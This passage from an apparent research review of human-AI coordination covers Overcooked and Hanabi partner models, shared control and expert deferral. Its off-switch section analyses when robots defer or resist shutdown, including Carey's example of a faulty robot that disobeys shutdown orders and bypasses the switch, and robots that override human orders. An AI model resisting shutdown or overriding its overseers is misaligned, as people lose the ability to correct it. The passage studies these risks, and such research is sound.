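| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| MEP population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| GAMMA model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| One clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
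| GAMMA model of human play only | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA model of the MEP population, adjusted with human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

Agents trained with partners sampled from a model usually scored higher than agents trained directly with the original partners. One exception was the MEP population in Counter Circuit, where the gain was not significant (p = .64). The other was the human data in the tomato kitchen, where the GAMMA agent scored lower than the clone-trained one, but not significantly.

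The single clone is the most important row for the dispute over variety and fidelity. It beat the Fictitious Co-Play population in both kitchens, the opposite of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues trained Fictitious Co-Play with only eight seeds instead of 32, a different learning algorithm and about a tenth as much training for the final agent, so their version of it may have been weaker. But the clone also beat the much stronger MEP population in the tomato kitchen, by 85.3 to 64.0, and lost to it in Counter Circuit. Neither variety nor fidelity seems to win everywhere, plausibly because human recordings are most valuable where several approaches are reasonable and artificial partners overlook some of them. The CoMeDi population, for example, never discovered tomato soup, and a model trained on its games couldn't discover it either.

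The agent that used both sources had the highest score in both kitchens, but how much the human games added is less clear. The fairest comparison is with the GAMMA model of the same MEP population without human data. The combined agent led by 10 points in Counter Circuit, nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so that lead is probably real. In the tomato kitchen it led by 4.8 points, only a little more than one standard error. Its lead there over the plain clone-trained agent was not significant either (p = .43).

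Retraining the model on a few human games can also make the agent worse. In an earlier round of testing with people, Liang and colleagues retrained the whole model, including the encoder, on such games. The resulting agent did very well in Counter Circuit but scored only 34 in the tomato kitchen, where retraining only the decoder gave 104. They blame overfitting, meaning the model learned the quirks of the few recorded games too closely. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model largely fixed this.

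Testing with human proxies instead of people would have suggested a different conclusion about the human data. With people in Counter Circuit, the combined agent scored 91 and the clone-trained agent scored 54. With a held-out proxy, the combined agent had no great advantage, presumably because the clone-trained agent had practiced with something very like the proxy.

Participants mostly commented on whether an agent adjusted to them. One noticed that an agent trained with GAMMA moved aside when it was in the way, while other agents blocked the path. Another said the clone-trained agent ignored the onions they had put on the counter for it. Participants got better over successive games, so the scores partly reflect people learning to work with the agents.

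### Varying the kitchen instead of the partner

Carroll and colleagues had suggested that self-play might be enough if a single agent had to learn every kitchen. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Their results were better than one might expect, given that the agent never trains with an unfamiliar partner.

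Jha and colleagues began with a simple game in which two agents, red and blue, start on opposite sides of a grid and are rewarded when they stand on different green squares. In self-play on one fixed grid, a pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails when red meets a blue partner from a pair that settled on the reverse. The researchers then randomized the green squares and starting positions in every training game, but left out the fixed grid. When agents from separate training runs met on that grid for the first time, they got 0.931 of the maximum reward. A perfectly responsive agent would get 0.955.

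A rule like "red goes up" doesn't work if the squares keep moving. The agents need a rule that depends on the situation, such as heading for whichever square the other agent isn't approaching. There are probably fewer good rules of this kind, so pairs trained separately are less likely to learn different ones. This would explain how training on varied layouts can prepare an agent for new partners.

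For Overcooked, the researchers wrote a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ different solvable kitchens and trained agents by self-play across them, with no human data or partner population. In their human study, these agents scored higher than agents trained with populations, and people rated them above all the other agents for cooperation. This is the strongest support so far for the idea that the range of situations an agent has met matters more than whether its partner behaved like a person.

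*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) varies both the kitchen and the partner during training. The agent's partners are frozen earlier versions of itself, and it practices most on the pairs of kitchen and partner with which it scores lowest. Similar methods for competitive games choose the situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible play, but in this study, choosing by score alone worked better for cooperation. In all five unfamiliar test kitchens, the agent did better with human proxies than three other methods that vary the kitchen. The paper also reports better results with real people, but none of the three other methods was a standard population method or a clone-trained agent.

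Zhang and colleagues combine the two kinds of variety more directly. Jha and colleagues had tried this but got poor results with standard networks. Zhang and colleagues first train six agents by self-play across many generated kitchens and save early, middle and late versions of each, as in Fictitious Co-Play. They then train the main agent with these saved versions as partners, again across many kitchens. Their important addition is a second task in which the agent predicts, at every step, what the kitchen will look like next. It can't do this well without anticipating its partner's move.

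The 73 participants each played in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent scored significantly higher with them than all five other agents did, including the self-play agent trained across many kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way. The new agent had not trained in either kitchen, while the four population-based agents had trained in the kitchen where they were tested.

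The agent seems to form some idea of how good its partner is. In one situation in the ring, one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a skilled partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, apparently counting on the partner to supply the last onion. With a weak partner, it goes to the pot that needs one, so at least one soup gets started. This comparison used artificial partners, but when the researchers applied the same skill estimates to the human games, the estimates loosely matched the experience people reported.

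It is hard to tell whether the varied partners or the prediction task improved results with people, because the new agent differs from the self-play agent trained across many kitchens in both. Zhang and colleagues tested removing the prediction task only in games between artificial agents, where scores clearly fell. Greater variety among partners does not explain the result either. On the researchers' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, the new agent's partners scored 0.30, slightly below the Fictitious Co-Play partners and well below CoMeDi's 0.43. The human study also had no clone-trained agent, so it shows which kind of variety works best but adds nothing to Liang and colleagues' comparison of variety with fidelity.

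### Hanabi: conventions that people cannot read

In Overcooked, people can usually see what an agent is doing, even if they can't see why. Understanding a partner is much harder in Hanabi. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and they have to work together to play cards in the right order, using hints about color or number. The highest score is 25, and in the version researchers usually use, three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. There are far too few hints to describe every card, so good players agree that a hint will mean more than it literally says.

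Self-play is extremely good at producing such agreements. The best self-play programs average 24.61 points when playing with copies of themselves. But if a person has not learned a program's agreements, the two will misread each other's hints.

One remedy, Other-Play, targets arbitrary conventions, such as using "red" to mean that the newest card is playable. "Blue" would work just as well, so the method repeatedly swaps the colors during training. Giving one color a private meaning then no longer helps, and the agent has to find strategies that work whatever the colors are called.

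This still doesn't guarantee that people will like the resulting agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu and colleagues (2021) had people play with an Other-Play agent and with a program that followed handwritten rules, without telling them which was which. Although the teams' scores did not differ significantly, people clearly preferred the rule-based program and rated it higher on nearly everything, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood it.

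Training with a copy of human play can produce an agent that does well with real Hanabi players. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested an agent trained with a human clone and a second agent that combined learning with search and was designed to stay close to human play. People of varying skill played with unfamiliar partners under random usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that their speed would not reveal which players were agents. Both agents outscored human experts who played in the same role and had over 500 hours of experience. The advantage came mostly from games with non-experts, and experts did better than the agents when paired with other experts. There were few games in each group, and the experts were not playing under their usual conditions, since experienced players normally choose partners they know and discuss strategy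 with them.

Studies like this are difficult to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built a standard set of human proxies for Hanabi (*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, 2025). They started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live, whose players share a set of written conventions. Clones of these players were fragile, scoring 0 in about 71% of three-player games among themselves.

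The researchers therefore let the clones improve through self-play, with a penalty for drifting away from human habits. Training minimized this sum:

(1 − λ) · L + λ · D

L is the usual reinforcement learning loss, which falls as the proxy plays better. D measures how far the proxy's choice of moves has drifted from the original clone's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight D gets. The share of three-player games scoring 0 fell to 0.27%, but the proxies became slightly worse at predicting human moves. The two-player proxies predict 63% of moves correctly, 3 to 8 percentage points less than the clones they came from. They still give hints about as often as people do, and know about as much about a card before playing it.

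Other researchers can't download the proxies. They get one run of 1,000 games with them through a website, which makes it hard to tune an agent to the test. They can train on a public set of 3,079 human games. The table shows some two-player results, all with proxies instead of people.

| Agent | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | None | 21.0 |
| Trained with a clone from the public games | 1,858 | 19.4 |
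| Fictitious Co-Play | None | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | None | 13.9 |
| Self-play | None | 10.2 |
| The clone itself, from the public games | 1,858 | 2.1 |
| Trained with a clone from the full collection | 101,096 | 22.6 |

Fictitious Co-Play does much worse in Hanabi than in Overcooked, even with 36 seeds and four saved versions of each. Strouse and colleagues had warned that complicated games might need an unrealistically large population. Hanabi allows an enormous number of possible codes, and a few dozen training runs are unlikely to find the one a particular group of people uses. The result comes from only one trained agent, though, so some of the shortfall could be bad luck.

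The best agent trained without human data uses Off-Belief Learning rather than a variety of partners. This method first trains an agent to take hints literally, as if its partner had no conventions, and then builds further strategies on that in stages. People also understand the literal meaning of a hint, so the agent starts with some common ground with them.

The two clone-trained agents show how much the amount of human data matters. With two players, the agent trained with a clone built from the public games beat every population and self-play method, even though the clone itself played very badly. As in Overcooked, a poor copy of a person was much more useful as a training partner than as a player. With three players, there were only 1,221 public games, and the clone-trained agent scored 11.9, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play. Using a clone built from the full collection raised the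 score to 18.8.

Those top scores probably overstate the benefit of fidelity. The clone that the agent trained with and the proxies that tested it both came from the full collection, so the agent had practiced with a partner similar to the ones in its test. The proxies also represent the conventions of one online community, and an agent could do badly with them but well with people who don't know those conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the real test of the proxies would be to have them play with people, which they leave for future work.

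## Deciding when to defer: the off-switch model, shared control and simulated experts

In Overcooked and Hanabi, both players know what counts as success, so deferring mostly means letting a partner pass or going along with their choice of soup. An assistant often doesn't know exactly what the person wants, so it has to weigh its own best guess against the decision of someone who knows the goal better but makes mistakes. If it trains in simulation, it learns how common those mistakes are from its simulated partner, and an unrealistic one can teach it to defer too much or too little.

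### The Off-Switch Game

In an assistance game, a person and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The assistant has to infer this from what the person does. The best-known example, from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), is a very small game used to study when a robot would have a reason to let a person switch it off. Researchers have since trained an assistant in a large assistance game set in Minecraft.

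The robot is considering an action that could help or harm the person. It can act straight away, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Being off is worth 0.

If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows the action when it helps and stops it when it does harm. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both outcomes. A robot that is certain of the outcome gains nothing by waiting, and could do worse if the person makes a mistake.

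Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person knows which it is, but makes the wrong decision with probability ε.

- Acting yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average.
- Deferring yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.4 × 10 × ε = 6 − 10ε. A good action goes ahead unless the person errs, and a bad one goes ahead only if they do.

Deferring is better than acting when 6 − 10ε is more than 2, so the person's error rate, ε, has to be below 0.4. The assistant would also be wrong 40% of the time if it acted on its own best guess. When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as here, the assistant should defer if the person is wrong less often than it would be.

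Now suppose the assistant learned the error rate from a simulated person who was more reliable, or less reliable, than the real one.

| Error rate of the simulated person | What the assistant learns | Error rate of the real person | What it gets | What it could have got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defer | 0.45 | 1.5 | 2, by acting |
| 0.5 | Act | 0.1 | 2 | 5, by deferring |

The assistant trained with a faultless person defers too much. The one trained with an erratic person overrides someone who is right nine times out of ten, which reduces the payoff by six times as much. If the real person is right at least half the time, deferring too much can reduce the payoff by at most 1 in this example, while wrongly overriding can reduce it by up to 4.

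Getting the person's error rate wrong does harm only if the assumed and true rates fall on opposite sides of 0.4. A simulated person who never errs can stand in for a real one who errs 30% of the time, because the assistant's best policy is the same with both.

The simulated person's decisions must have some connection to the hidden goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the person presses the switch at random, the robot never does better by waiting, however uncertain it is, because being switched off then gives it no information about the action.

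Real people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a "noisily rational" person, who allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β makes the person more erratic. With β = 5, the person errs about 12% of the time when a decision is worth 10 points and about 45% of the time when it is worth 1 point. A simulated person with a single error rate could not match both of these rates.

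If the robot's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best option is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the chance of permission rises with the action's value, and E[π′] is its average. Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore worth more when the robot is more uncertain or the person responds more sharply to how good or bad the action is. It is worth less when the robot thinks the person is likely to overrule it for no good reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what to do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

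A designer can't solve the problem just by making the robot less certain. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss in usefulness was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

*The Off-Switch Game* also assumes that the person is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If there are other sources, the robot might have a reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) covers cases where the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI may then have a reason not to defer even to a perfectly rational person, because it may know something they don't. Giving the person more information, or the AI less, can make the AI defer less.

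### When the assistant has the wrong model of the person

The worked example varies only the person's error rate. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) also studied robots with a wrong idea of what people might care about. In their model, a simulated, noisily rational person gives a robot a series of orders. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders so far, then decides whether to obey the latest one.

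If its model is correct, an optimal robot obeys every order only if the person never errs. Otherwise it sometimes disobeys, which leaves the person better off. When the person is more erratic, the robot can eventually add more value, but it takes longer to learn what they want from their orders.

The effect of assuming the wrong error rate depends on how the robot infers what a person wants. The best possible robot combines the person's orders with prior expectations about what people want. It weighs the two according to how reliable it thinks the orders are, so a wrong rate can change what it does. A simpler robot ignores prior expectations and picks the preferences that make the person's orders most likely. Assuming a different β scales all the inferred preferences by the same factor, which leaves the best action unchanged. This robot also obeys the first order whenever any robot of this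 general type would. So an assistant can manage without an accurate estimate of how often people err, at least if their mistakes follow the noisily rational pattern. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that real people's mistakes do not follow it.

Leaving out something the person cares about does more damage than including something irrelevant. Suppose someone tells a delivery robot to take the long way around to avoid waking the neighbors, but the robot's model of that person's preferences covers only time and battery charge. The order then looks like a mistake to the robot. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features made the safer error of obeying too often, and still learned the right preferences in the end.

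Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless. It then calculates whether it would have obeyed each order if that order had been the first. The simpler robot should nearly always obey a first order, so if this robot often wouldn't have, its model is probably missing something and it goes on obeying. In simulations, the check helped robots whose models lacked features and did not hurt the others.

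Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that a robot's uncertainty helps only if the rest of its programming is right. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for assistance games. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, in which case the robot calculates 54 where the true value is −50.

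The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both better than 1. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because no possible preference in the robot's model would make shutting down the right choice. The robot can only interpret an order to shut down as a mistake, even though in its model the person errs less than 1% of the time. The disaster happens in 5% of games, and the average loss is 2.5, which is more than the game's best payoff.

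More realistic human partners would not fix this, since the fault is in the robot's reward. If programmers hard-wire the robot to shut down on command, the average payoff rises to 0.9, but a faulty robot will still bypass the switch if it can. Carey tried adding a reward for shutting down. A large reward made even the robot without the fault shut itself down. A reward that only offset what the robot would lose by shutting down stopped working as soon as avoiding the switch brought a slight benefit.

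The check that Milli and colleagues proposed can also fail, because a robot that can't tell two actions apart might predict every order correctly and still carry out the wrong one. Carey would rather have a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong.

The example is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs are correct. But that assumption is a serious limitation, because a shutdown switch is mainly for failures that nobody planned for.

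### Sharing the controls

In shared control, a person and a program steer the same machine, so the program has to decide many times a second whether to override the person. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied this problem in Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The copilot program cannot see the flags and has to infer the landing site from the pilot's commands.

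The copilot estimates the total future reward, Q, that would follow from each possible action. It considers an action acceptable if

Q(action) − Q(worst) ≥ (1 − α) × [Q(best) − Q(worst)]

The copilot then carries out the acceptable action closest to the pilot's command. The tolerance α runs from 0, where the copilot always does what it calculates is best, to 1, where it always obeys. Suppose the worst action has a value of 0, the best 10 and the pilot's choice 5. With a tolerance of 0.6, an acceptable action needs a value of at least 4, so the copilot carries out the pilot's choice. With a tolerance of 0.4, the minimum is 6, so the copilot overrides it. Reddy and colleagues wanted the copilot to stay close to the pilot's command because people steer by watching the effects of their own actions, and steer worse if the machine keeps ignoring them.

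The researchers built three simulated pilots. The laggy pilot is a skilled program that repeats its previous action 85% of the time, like someone with slow reactions. The noisy pilot is equally skilled but acts at random 30% of the time. The sensor pilot pushes sideways toward the landing site and never fires the main engine, so it shows where to go but can't fly. The best tolerance was about 0.5 for the laggy and noisy pilots, and 0 for the sensor pilot.

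Reddy and colleagues also ran a cross-simulator test. The table gives the share of landings that succeeded.

| Copilot trained with | Flying with the sensor pilot | Flying with the laggy pilot | Flying with the noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Sensor pilot | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy pilot | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy pilot | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The researchers take this as a hint that the copilot trained with the sensor pilot learned an unusual way of assisting. Comparisons between copilots flying with the same pilot suggest otherwise. With the other two pilots, the copilot trained with the sensor pilot did about as well as any, allowing for chance in only 100 landings per pairing, while the copilot trained with the laggy pilot never succeeded with the sensor pilot. The sensor pilot, which could not fly at all, seems to have produced the most versatile copilot,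 perhaps because it left most of the flying to the copilot.

Twelve people then played with and without a copilot. Each landed successfully more often and crashed less often with it. The teams succeeded more often than the copilot flying alone, but also crashed more often. Some players found the copilot inconsistent and too quick to stabilize the craft.

We can learn little about the simulated pilots from these results, because this copilot never trained with them. It practiced without a pilot and then learned from each player's own games. In a smaller study, four people flew a real quadrotor that had to land on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. They worked out a division of labor, first turning the camera toward the object and then leaving the flying to the copilot. When flying alone, they gave commands at a steady rate throughout.

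*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (Sha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated operators by their effect on real people. Its copilot adds small corrections while a person uses a robot arm for fiddly jobs such as fitting a gear onto a shaft. The researchers recorded less than five minutes of people doing each job and made two simulated operators from the recordings. One was a behavior clone, and the other found recorded commands similar to the current one and replayed a short stretch of what the person had done next.

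Novices on the gear task succeeded more often and worked faster with the copilot trained with the replaying operator than with the one trained with the clone, and they said it followed their intentions better. This is probably because a copilot's corrections move the arm to positions that aren't in the recordings, where clones are least reliable. The replaying operator always did something a person had done, but it also had random disturbances added to its commands, so variety may have helped as well as fidelity. Sha and colleagues didn't train the same kind of copilot with a purely artificial operator, such as a laggy one, so the study doesn't show that the human recordings were necessary.

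They also assume that people behave the same way with a copilot as without one. They acknowledge this limitation, and the quadrotor pilots clearly behaved differently with a copilot.

Another approach is to let the person decide when to hand control to the AI. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026), clinicians used a robot to navigate a laboratory model of blood vessels. When they could choose which sections to leave to the AI, they succeeded slightly more often than when they controlled the robot directly, even though the AI did poorly by itself. Because the clinicians judged when the AI would err, it did not need a model of their errors.

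### Handing cases to experts

Learning to defer applies the same reasoning to separate cases, such as X-rays or loan applications. A program called a router assigns each case to either an AI model or a human expert. A simple router sends experts the cases where the model is least certain. A better one should also consider which experts are likely to get the case right, which requires many examples of each expert's decisions.

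Real experts' decisions are expensive to collect, so researchers often simulate the experts. A common kind of simulated expert is always right about some categories and guesses at the others. In *FiFAR*, Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023) found only two public collections of real decisions suitable for studying deferral to a team of experts. One has 4,374 X-rays, and the other has 1,471 tweets, with about 87 judgments from each worker.

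Alves and colleagues created 50 synthetic fraud analysts to review applications for bank accounts. A formula calculates each analyst's probability of error on each application from the application's details and sometimes the AI model's fraud score. The program then flips the correct answer with that probability. Some analysts rely heavily on the AI's score, some consider only a few details, and some are more likely to wrongly reject older customers.

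The researchers compared sending suspicious cases to analysts at random with two methods that predicted each analyst's errors. Lower scores are better, and the AI model alone scored 918. With the full mix of analysts, random assignment scored 746 to 768 and the prediction methods scored 765 to 790, so modeling the experts made the results worse. When all the analysts were of one simpler type, such as those who mostly followed the AI, the better prediction method beat random assignment. Whether modeling the experts helped therefore depended on how complex the programmers had made the simulated analysts. Alves and colleagues say that nobody should use synthetic analysts in place of real data to train a system for actual use.

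Few tests so far have used real experts. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) describe their test in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* as the first on medical images to use real readers' judgments. They used 324 chest X-rays that up to ten radiologists had read with and without AI help. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists 91.9%, and the radiologists with AI help 92.3%.

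In the only test where neither the human readings nor the AI's answers were simulated, ordinary learning to defer reached only 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. On two larger collections, where the human readings were real but the researchers had simulated the AI's answers, the method beat both the AI and the humans. Sun and colleagues suspect that the smaller collection gave the router too little to learn from.

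Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the router had a third option of passing the case to a radiologist along with the AI's advice. It handed over about 38% of cases. A router that knew only which disease was in question did as well as any other, so it needed to learn only who was good at diagnosing which disease. But the researchers pooled the ten radiologists into a single simulated reader and used readings recorded beforehand, so no radiologist worked with the router.

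Deferring a case to a person can change how well that person decides. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports an experiment with wildlife conservation images in which people became more accurate if they knew the AI had deferred but didn't see its answer. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians did better when the AI withheld answers likely to mislead them, but knowing that it had withheld an answer made them miss more real problems.

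A router tends to send people the cases that are hard for the AI, which may be mostly of one kind. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) simulated this with 226 real participants, who were less accurate overall when one category dominated the cases they received.

The worked example used a fixed error rate ε, but in these studies ε depends partly on the assistant's own policy. Suppose a person errs 35% of the time on an ordinary mix of cases, and the assistant should defer to them. If it then sends them a monotonous stream of hard cases and their error rate rises to 45%, deferring is no longer the better choice. Researchers can't detect this effect using recorded decisions or a synthetic expert with fixed error rates.

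### People who want to be in charge

In all these models, deference matters only for the decisions it leads to, but people may also care about having a say. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested this in Overcooked with an AI cook that let people encourage or discourage jobs such as delivering soup and putting onions in pots. The cook had first trained in self-play, with extra rewards or penalties for these jobs that changed at random from game to game. It could observe these rewards and penalties, so it learned a different style of play for each combination.

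The 116 participants earned a bonus for every dish and played with three cooks: one they could adjust, one whose settings they could see but not change, and one with hidden settings. At equal scores, they rated the adjustable cook as more effective and more enjoyable than the one with visible, fixed settings, by nearly one point on a 21-point scale. They found these two cooks equally predictable, so predictability alone can't explain the preference. When they chose a partner for the last round, they were most likely to pick the adjustable cook. They liked a cook better if it seemed to follow its settings, especially if they had chosen the settings themselves.

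In three of the five kitchens, people mostly encouraged one job and discouraged the other, even though other settings would have scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think people wanted a partner whose behavior they could anticipate. The stakes were low, and people might give up less performance for control if mistakes had serious consequences.

If the person in the worked example valued being in charge at 1 point, deferring would yield 7 − 10ε and would be the better choice up to an error rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4. A simulated partner rewarded only for soup gives an agent no reason to learn to defer on these grounds, however closely the partner's movements around the kitchen match a person's.

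## Minecraft: eight models of the human builder compared

*The Off-Switch Game* involves a single decision. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a much larger assistance game, set in a simplified version of Minecraft. They made eight simulated partners and trained a separate assistant with each, keeping the task and training method the same, so their results show how the choice of partner changes the assistant.

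### The building task

A person and an assistant build a house out of blocks. The person sees the target house as a transparent blueprint laid over the game, but the assistant doesn't see it at all. They can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the target from the blocks the person places and breaks.

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each containing air or one of nine other types of block. There are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. There are over 10⁴⁰⁰ possible targets, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20. The targets are houses that people designed freely in Minecraft, and the researchers kept some out of training for testing. Real houses have regular features such as level walls, so a few blocks reveal a lot about the rest.

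Both players gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each incorrect change, no matter who makes it. Placing a block therefore raises the immediate expected score only if the assistant gives it a better than 50% chance of being right. Digging out a foundation requires little knowledge of the target, but the assistant should leave the final decorations to the person unless it has good evidence about them.

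### Predicting the house, then planning

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant trained with the basic version built none of the house, and the one trained with the best variant built only 7%. Early in training, an assistant with no information about the target gets most blocks wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. The shared reward also depends on the builder's moves, which makes it hard to tell whether the assistant's moves helped.

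The new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates working out what the human is trying to build from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by combining self-play with search.

1. A neural network with a memory takes in the game so far. It estimates which block belongs in each cell, what the builder will do next, which assistant actions look promising, and how much reward is still to come.
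2. A search tries out possible continuations. It picks an assistant action, draws a reply from the predicted builder actions, and scores the result against the predicted house. In training, it does this 100 times before each move.
3. The assistant favors the actions that the search tried most often.
4. The network then trains on the finished games, where the target and the builder's actual moves are known.

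With a behavior clone as the builder, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did equally well in tests without the search, so the advantage over PPO came from better training rather than extra computation during play.

This assistant's network learns from the simulated builder what a builder is likely to do next and what each move implies about the target house. An unrealistic builder could therefore worsen both the assistant's timing and its guesses about the house.

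### Eight simulated builders

Two of the builders maximize reward. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero to build known houses alone. The PPO builder's training included a bonus for randomness, so it behaves roughly like the noisily rational person in the off-switch model.

Three more of the models are behavior clones. The researchers recorded 18 games by five people. In nine, the person built alone, and in the other nine an experienced player helped without seeing the target. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the assisted games and one from all 18. Unlike the clones in the 2019 Overcooked study, these have a memory, which made them better at predicting people. Memory also lets a single clone imitate builders of different skill levels, because its early moves can determine how it plays the rest of the game.

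The last three builders use piKL, a method that adds planning to a clone. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, developed it because clones of strong players tend to play worse than the players themselves. A piKL player chooses its moves to maximize approximately

expected reward − λ · D

D penalizes drifting from the clone, as the Hanabi proxies' training did, but piKL applies the penalty while searching for each move. A larger λ keeps the player closer to the clone. In chess, the right amount of search improved both skill and prediction. A clone of players rated about 1900 predicted 53.2% of their moves by itself and 54.3% with search, but only 52.4% when the search departed too far from the clone.

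The table compares the builders with real people. Prediction error is cross-entropy, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took. Lower is better. The last two columns show how much of the house each builder completed working alone.

| Simulated builder | Prediction error, people alone | Prediction error, people with an assistant | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
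|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Clone, solo games | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Clone, assisted games | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Clone, all games | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo games | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
| piKL, assisted games | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all games | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

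If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, guessing at random among the roughly 20,000 actions would score about 10. The PPO builder did worse because it gave high probability to moves that people didn't make. Both reward maximizers also nearly finished the house in five minutes, while people built less than half of it in that time.

The clones, by contrast, predicted single moves best but built far too slowly, probably because small errors led them into unfamiliar situations. So a model can predict a person's next move well and still imitate that person poorly over a whole game.

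The piKL builder based on all the games comes close to people on both measures. Its pace is weaker evidence of realism than it looks, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose how strongly it planned partly by comparing its pace with people's. Pulling the builder more strongly toward the clone improved its predictions but slowed its building.

The piKL builders are also least realistic when working with an assistant, the situation that matters most for training one. Planning raised the prediction error by 0.07 to 0.12 for people building alone, but by 0.21 to 0.23 for people with an assistant. This is probably because the piKL builders plan as though the other player will do nothing. A person who expects help might outline a foundation and leave the digging to the assistant, but a piKL builder's planning would not lead it to do that.

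### Pairing each assistant with each builder

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each builder and tested every assistant with every builder for 100 houses. The table gives the average number of blocks the builder placed or broke, so a lower number means the assistant saved the builder more work. The median covers all eight test builders, including the one the assistant trained with.

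| Builder used in training | Median over all test builders | Tested with the clone of all games | Tested with piKL, all games | Tested with AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 200 | 250 | 519 |
| PPO | 227 | 191 | 230 | 368 |
| AlphaZero | 212 | 192 | 215 | 346 |
| Clone, solo games | 204 | 164 | 208 | 462 |
| Clone, assisted games | 190 | 163 | 204 | 358 |
| Clone, all games | 201 | 166 | 204 | 357 |
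| piKL, solo games | 181 | 171 | 192 | 319 |
| piKL, assisted games | 176 | 166 | 187 | 316 |
| piKL, all games | 182 | 159 | 183 | 352 |

The builders completed a median of 84% to 89% of the house, depending on the assistant, and 87% without one, so they weren't saving effort by leaving more of it unfinished.

The assistants trained with reward maximizers helped least. With the clone of all games, they saved only 8 or 9 actions, while the others saved 29 to 41. The assistants trained with clones worked well with clones but less well with the more competent piKL builders. The assistants trained with piKL did well with both.

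The clone of all games predicted people better than any other builder, but the assistant trained with it did worse than all three trained with piKL builders. Perhaps an assistant that practices with a slow, error-prone builder learns too little about the later stages of building a house or about working with a competent partner.

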